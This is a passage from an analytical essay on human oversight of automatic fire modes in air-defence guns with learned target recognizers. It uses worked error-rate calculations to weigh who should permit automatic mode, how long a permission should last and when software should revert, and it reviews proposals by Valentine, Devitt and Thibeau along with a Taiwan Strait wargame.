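A wrong engagement here means that the gun fires at a track that isn't hostile. Suppose the recognizer does this for 0.001 of non-hostile tracks inside its validated envelope and 0.05 outside it, and that conditions are inside the envelope 80% of the time. If the battery always used automatic mode and nobody checked, the average would be:

*0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0108*

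That is about 11 wrong engagements per 1,000 non-hostile tracks. Ten of the 11 occur during the 20% of the time when the conditions are bad.

Now add a judge who wrongly bars automatic mode in 10% of the good cases and catches 90% of the bad ones. The judge therefore permits automatic mode in 90% of good cases and 10% of bad ones. Bayes' rule gives the share of permitted cases that are really outside the envelope:

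*(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.74 = 2.7%*

The error rate in automatic mode follows from that share:

*0.973 × 0.001 + 0.027 × 0.05 = 0.0023*

If the judge catches only half the bad cases, 12.2% of permitted cases are outside the envelope and the rate is 0.0070. The calculation assumes that non-hostile tracks are equally common in good and bad conditions.

| Judge | Good cases permitted | Bad cases permitted | Wrong engagements per 1,000 non-hostile tracks |
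|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 100% | 10.8 |
| Catches 90% of bad cases | 90% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Catches 50% of bad cases | 90% | 50% | 7.0 |
| Refuses half of all requests at random | 50% | 50% | 10.8 |
| Never wrong | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |

The judge who refuses at random could be a cautious general who knows nothing about the weather at the site. The gun spends half as much time in automatic mode, so it makes fewer wrong engagements in that mode overall, but the mode is no safer when the general allows it. The battery also loses automatic mode for half of the time when it would have been safe.

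In this calculation, the error rate falls when the judge can tell good conditions from bad ones, whatever the judge's rank. Who can do that depends on the condition. The duty officer can measure haze, while a brigade commander with a regional forecast might catch only half of the foggy mornings. The commander could be the better judge of a new decoy, because the brigade's intelligence staff would probably hear of it first.

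The good judge catches 90% of bad cases. Only 2.7% of the cases this judge permits are outside the envelope, but they cause 58% of the remaining wrong engagements. A judge who caught 99% of bad cases would lower the rate of wrong engagements from 2.3 to 1.1 per 1,000. The rate also depends on how often the conditions hold in a given place. If they held only half the time, the judge who catches 90% would leave a rate of 5.9 per 1,000.

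A brigade commander could improve on the duty officer's judgement by checking it independently. Suppose both must agree to automatic mode, the duty officer catches 90% of bad cases, the brigade commander catches 50%, and each wrongly bars 10% of good ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, the rate falls from 2.3 to 1.7 per 1,000, and the battery loses automatic mode in 19% of good cases instead of 10%. If the brigade commander just reads the duty officer's form and agrees, the rate stays at 2.3. Patriot's standing procedures before 2003 suggest that this is a serious risk.

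### Asking during an attack

A request to a higher headquarters also takes time. Suppose replies take 5 minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short replies are common and a few are very long. The share that arrives in time is:

*1 − exp(−time available ÷ average reply time)*

With 2 minutes available, the chance of a reply in time is 1 − exp(−2 ÷ 5), or 33%. In the other two-thirds of cases, the battery has to fight in semi-automatic mode, whatever the headquarters would have answered. To send 90% of its replies within 2 minutes, the headquarters would have to cut its average reply time to about 52 seconds.

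The exponential distribution overstates how many replies arrive in time, because it includes some that come almost instantly. In practice, someone has to take the call, find the officer with the authority and explain the situation. If every reply took exactly 5 minutes, none would arrive in time. If jamming leaves the link working in only 70% of attacks, the share of requests answered in time drops from 33% to 23%.

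These figures apply to a defence that has only minutes to act. A commander who plans to send armed drones on a search tomorrow morning can wait five minutes, or even five hours, for an answer. The delay is therefore a strong argument against requiring commanders to ask senior command for permission in air defence, but a weak argument against requiring it for planned attacks.

### How long a permission should last

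The sample order avoids this delay by granting permission in advance. But conditions can change after the duty officer has checked them. Suppose they lapse at a rate *L* of 0.1 an hour, which means that good conditions last 10 hours on average, and that once lapsed they stay bad until the next check. The probability that they still hold *t* hours after a check is exp(−*Lt*). Averaging this over the *T* hours between checks and subtracting it from 1 gives the share of permitted time that is really outside the envelope:

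*1 − (1 − exp(−LT)) ÷ (LT)*

| Time between checks | Time outside the envelope | Wrong engagements per 1,000 non-hostile tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 25% | 13.2 |
| 1 hour | 5% | 3.4 |
| 15 minutes | 1.2% | 1.6 |

For short intervals, the share is close to half of *L* × *T*, so checking twice as often roughly halves the exposure. But each extra check takes the duty officer's attention away from the sky. Hourly checks add up to 24 a day, and checks every 15 minutes add up to 96. At that rate, a tired crew would soon start filling in results from memory instead of checking.

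The 6-hour permission gives a worse rate than the 10.8 in the earlier example with no check at all, because the two calculations assume different conditions. In the earlier one, conditions are bad 20% of the time. Here, once conditions turn bad, they stay bad until the next check, which exaggerates the danger of fog that comes and goes but is about right for snowfall or a new decoy. This calculation also assumes that each check is perfect. Still, a commander who signs a 6-hour permission after a careful check could easily believe that the initial check covers the whole period.

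### When the radio is dead

In the Marine Corps Gazette (2025), Major Candace Valentine, a military lawyer, proposes that headquarters approve "springing authorities" in advance, which would take effect once a unit becomes isolated and stated conditions hold. Her proposal is broader than the air defence rule for lost communications because it covers military powers in general, and automatic modes would be only one possible use. Her example is a captain who commands anti-ship and anti-aircraft batteries on a thinly populated Japanese island. The unit lost contact with headquarters two days ago, a trawler offshore seems to be jamming it, and armed aircraft are overhead.

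Valentine answers three objections. Junior leaders have less experience and no large staff, but she thinks training and the attached conditions can make up for much of this. Isolated units might act inconsistently, but they might also do so without prior instructions. Delegation could escalate a conflict, but the captain may already fire in self-defence, and written conditions might restrain an overeager captain.

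Her replies are convincing for decisions that depend on the enemy's behaviour, which the captain can see, but less so for a learned recognizer. Isolation is a good reason to let a junior commander decide more, but it doesn't make the recognizer better in fog. Isolation also cuts the unit off from news of decoys, software faults and changes to civilian traffic. So when the radio fails, a force could sensibly widen a captain's authority to shoot while narrowing the permission for automatic fire.

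The sample order's hourly checks of light, visibility and snow need no radio, so the standing permission remains valid for a while without contact. It ends after 12 hours because by then the crew could have missed a warning about a new decoy. If the brigade instead had to renew the permission every hour, a 6-hour jamming attack would end automatic mode within the first hour or, if the crew carried on regardless, raise the share of time outside the envelope to 25%.

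An enemy who learned that the battery could fire automatically when isolated might jam it to provoke a mistake. If isolation instead ended automatic fire, the enemy might jam the battery before a mass attack. Valentine suggests that publishing some conditional rules could deter an enemy. That could work for a conditional promise to retaliate, but the expiry time in the sample order would be worth keeping secret.

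### Deciding in advance, as patients do

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a fuller version of such an order, called an advance control directive. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which a patient decides which treatments to accept before becoming too ill to choose. A commander would decide in advance what an autonomous system may do when it acts too fast for people to follow or is out of contact.

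The commander would prepare the document with lawyers, engineers, experienced operators and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They would simulate fast engagements in slow motion, so that people could examine each decision, and speed up simulations of slow missions such as long underwater patrols. The commander would then set the limits and sign the document.

Devitt lists nine things that such a directive might contain, including the terrain and weather, the permitted missions, the commander's attitude to risk, a division of responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander, and a record of what the system did and what was happening around it. The sample order lacks the last two and would be better with them. If the gun shot down a friendly drone, investigators would need to know whether visibility was really 5 km and whether the supplier had disclosed the recognizer's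 weaknesses.

Devitt admits that much evidence shows advance care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter in medicine, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations cover enough possibilities. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict an autonomous system to a few functions, and that the system can't change its mind about the agreement.

That reply deals with only part of the problem. Restricting the gun to one sector and a list of drones reduces the number of situations that the people writing its instructions have to imagine. But directives in medicine often fail because something unforeseen happens, and a gun that follows its instructions exactly would still follow them then. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when it is pointed at cardboard wheels, or when fog makes every vehicle look like a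 truck.

The time spent in simulation may be more useful than the document. Devitt argues that commanders who receive partial or misleading information can't properly take responsibility for what they sign, just as a patient's consent is doubtful if the doctor left out important facts. A brigade commander who had only read that the order requires 5 km of visibility might easily agree to 4 km. Watching the recognizer fail in simulated fog would help the commander understand why the order requires 5 km.

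### Software that switches itself back

Devitt also describes a system that uses its sensors to compare the weather and terrain with the baseline in its directive. The gun could use the same comparison to leave automatic mode by itself. If its instruments measured visibility below 5 km, the software would switch to semi-automatic and sound an alarm. The Pentagon's directive already requires something similar when a weapon reaches one of its limits.

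In the formula for time outside the envelope, lapses in visibility add almost nothing if the software checks visibility every minute instead of every hour. But the software can detect only the lapses it can measure. Suppose instruments detect 80% of lapses at once, and the other 20%, such as the appearance of new decoys, stay hidden until the next human review, which takes place every 6 hours. The share of time outside the envelope would be about 6%, compared with 25% for the 6-hour review alone. Automatic reversion would help a great deal here, but people would still have to look for the lapses that the instruments miss. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs might find some of them.

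Reversion has its own dangers:

- **A sudden workload.** The gun may switch back just as the largest wave of drones arrives, leaving a crew that was only supervising to take over within seconds. Patriot's crews found this difficult even when they had trained for it.
- **Flickering between modes.** If visibility hovers around 5 km, the mode could change every few seconds. The software could instead switch back below 5 km and let the battery commander restore automatic mode only after visibility has stayed above 6 km for ten minutes.
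- **Deliberate smoke.** An enemy who knows the limit could lay smoke to push the gun into semi-automatic mode, then attack with more drones than the crew can handle.
- **Confusion about the mode.** A crew that misses the alarm might make the opposite mistake to the Patriot tactical director's in 2003, and wait for a gun that is waiting for them.

The software should therefore be able to end automatic mode but never start it. If a faulty visibility meter ends automatic mode, the base may be less well defended in a mass attack, but the crew can still shoot. If a faulty meter could start automatic mode, the gun might fire in fog without anyone having chosen that mode. The base defence commander needs a way to override the reversion for the 20 minutes that the order allows, or the exception would be useless.

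### Extending weapons control status

Will Thibeau, who directs a military project at the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the armed forces already have the framework they need. In The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, he proposes applying weapons control status to autonomous weapons. The responsible commander would set the status to "hold", "tight" or "free", as air defence commanders do now. The most permissive status available to the commander would depend on how hard it is to tell enemies from others in that environment.

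In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, Thibeau expects little civilian traffic and large, obviously military targets, so "tight" or even "free" could be reasonable. In central Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, he says the weapon should be under "hold", with a person authorizing each engagement.

Officers already know these words, which helps in a crisis. Thibeau argues that the public could hold a named commander accountable for a status, while responsibility for an algorithm's behaviour is hard to assign to anyone. His strongest point is that the public already trusts commanders to set these statuses for human crews, so it is inconsistent not to trust them to do so for machines.

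But the existing terms don't specify whether a person or the software starts the launch. "Hold" also allows firing in self-defence, so under the usual definition an autonomous weapon in Tehran might fire by itself at something its software had classified as an attack. Thibeau removes that possibility by requiring a person to authorize each engagement, which adds an engagement mode to the status.

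"Weapons free" is especially risky with a learned recognizer because the order permits fire on every object absent from the recognizer's training data. A friendly helicopter missing from that data would be a legitimate target.

Thibeau's condition also differs from a validated envelope, the range of conditions in which the recognizer has passed tests. A person can easily tell a warship from a fishing boat on an empty sea, but the recognizer may still fail there if nobody has tested it in sea haze. His proposal could include a second limit, so that a commander could choose "tight" with automatic mode only where the environment is simple enough and the recognizer has passed tests in those conditions.

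The comparison with human crews is weaker than it looks for the same reason. A commander has spent a career learning how soldiers make mistakes, but knows a recognizer's mistakes only from test results. The strait may also be less simple than Thibeau assumes. In a crisis short of war, it could be full of fishing boats, some working for China's maritime militia.

### A wargame in the Taiwan Strait

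*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame set in such a crisis. Its 214 players had backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the armed forces and government. They formed 48 teams, each playing senior officials advising the President. The scenario, which also appears in a player briefing from the Hoover Institution (2023), begins with a Chinese exercise that looks like a rehearsal for invading Taiwan. The United States sends a carrier strike group, and Chinese militia boats manoeuvre dangerously close to its ships.

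The strike group's commander asks to switch on a new AI system that connects all the ships' defences. Players learn that full autonomy would make the ships 25 to 30% more effective in combat by letting them fire faster, but that the President must authorize the system's use. They may recommend one or more orders from a list. One order lets the software pick the target and fire, another lets it pick the target but has a person decide whether to fire, and a third leaves both decisions to people. Several others tell the ships to hold fire in various circumstances.

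The researchers randomly varied two things in what the teams read. The first was how often the system had assessed threats correctly in tests, either 70 to 85% or 95 to 99% of the time. The second was how well the crews and system had been prepared. Some teams read that the crews had only basic training on the system, and others read that the crews were well trained and the system had been tested in stressful conditions very similar to those in the strait.

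Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams recommended. This is surprising because the second description contains the kind of information a validated envelope would give a commander. But there were only 48 teams. If half of them saw each accuracy figure, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to 70% in the share of teams choosing a particular mode.

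The teams may also have had a good reason to treat both figures alike. If the system assessed 100 militia boats at 95% accuracy, it would get about five wrong, and a single error could start a war. Both 85% and 95% may have been far too low for officials who wanted to avoid that.

Joshua Keating, a journalist, played a later version on the Chinese side in autumn 2025. He writes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) that the players were congressional-style staffers and China specialists from both parties, and that they were told the system was 95% accurate. Every group kept a person in charge of the decision to fire, even as the crisis worsened. This is one participant's account of one event, but it fits the idea that people in senior roles prefer to restrict automatic fire.

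In the 2024 experiment, the script then had the President use the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it killed Chinese militia members. In Keating's game, the system opened fire by mistake even though the players had chosen to keep the decision with a human. The designers scripted both accidents, so they don't show how such weapons would behave. They do show that the players' position is weak because leaders can choose a mode without any guarantee that the equipment will operate in it or that other officials will follow it.

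Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI language models play the game. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose more often than the human teams to let the software pick targets for a person to fire at. The stated accuracy did not significantly affect any model's choices. In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) gave a similar crisis to one human committee and one run by GPT-4, but a single committee of each kind is little evidence of how either usually decides. All these models are now old, and newer ones may choose differently.

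The President held authority from the start of the wargame, so the results can't show whether a ship's captain would have chosen better. They suggest that senior officials might forbid automatic fire even where tests support it. In the airbase example, a ban would prevent every wrong engagement in automatic mode, but at dusk or at noon the crew could stop only nine of the twelve drones.

### What senior commanders add

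The players' caution points to the best reason for involving senior people: they may know the consequences of a mistake. A captain facing militia boats can judge the danger to the ship, but officials in Washington are better placed to judge whether sinking a boat would bring China into a war, or whether diplomats are about to settle the dispute. Headquarters staff also see tracks from other units and know about planned flights.

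Much of this knowledge can go into the order beforehand. A brigade that knows when friendly aircraft will return can close the gun's sector during those hours, which works even if the radio fails. This is harder with political information, because a government may not want to tell every battery why it has become more cautious. It could still withdraw the permission without saying why.

Another argument is that senior leaders are easier to hold accountable. Voters can remove a president and a legislature can question a general, but it makes little sense to blame a lieutenant who followed a standing procedure for the policy behind it. This is a good reason for a senior officer to sign the order and answer for its limits, but a weaker reason to make that officer approve each use, because a signature doesn't show that the officer influenced what happened.

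Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure that influence. They distinguish the duties an organization assigns to a person from the person's actual contribution to the outcome. Their model uses information theory to estimate this contribution by comparing how much the outcome depends on the person and on the automation. They find that the human share is often low even when people have major functions.

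They apply the model to operators, but it also fits commanders. If a general approves every request, an observer learns nothing from the answer about what will happen, so the general's measured influence is zero. General Austin's answers to requests for higher civilian casualty limits, as his deputy described them, would come close to that. A general who sometimes refuses, for reasons the battery doesn't know, has some influence. The model assumes that conditions don't change over time and that the analyst knows exactly how well the person and the machine perform, so it can't be expected to give a reliable score for a real battle.

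Senior control also slows the decision to use automatic mode. A battery commander who has to call the brigade, explain the need and wait for an answer is less likely to use it out of habit. Between nuclear powers, such delays could give leaders time to stop a crisis. Keating compares the feared "flash war" to the stock market crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to each other helped push the Dow Jones index down almost 9% within minutes.

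*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists the loss of human "firebreaks" among the risks researchers have raised, but says the arguments for such risks generally rest on strong pessimistic assumptions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which calls for urgent attention to autonomous weapons, accepts that faster decisions can give a force a material advantage in battle. A delay is well worth it if it prevents an unnecessary war, but during a drone attack the same delay can let the drones destroy the base's aircraft.

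The brigade could place its checks before and after use, by making the battery justify its standing permission every seven days, as the sample order does, and explain each use of automatic mode within a day. A commander who knows the brigade will read the explanation has a reason not to use the mode casually, but can still switch it on in seconds. These checks wouldn't stop a first mistake that starts a war, so for weapons aimed at another nuclear power's forces outside an open conflict, requiring a slow request to the top of the chain of command may still be worth the military risk.
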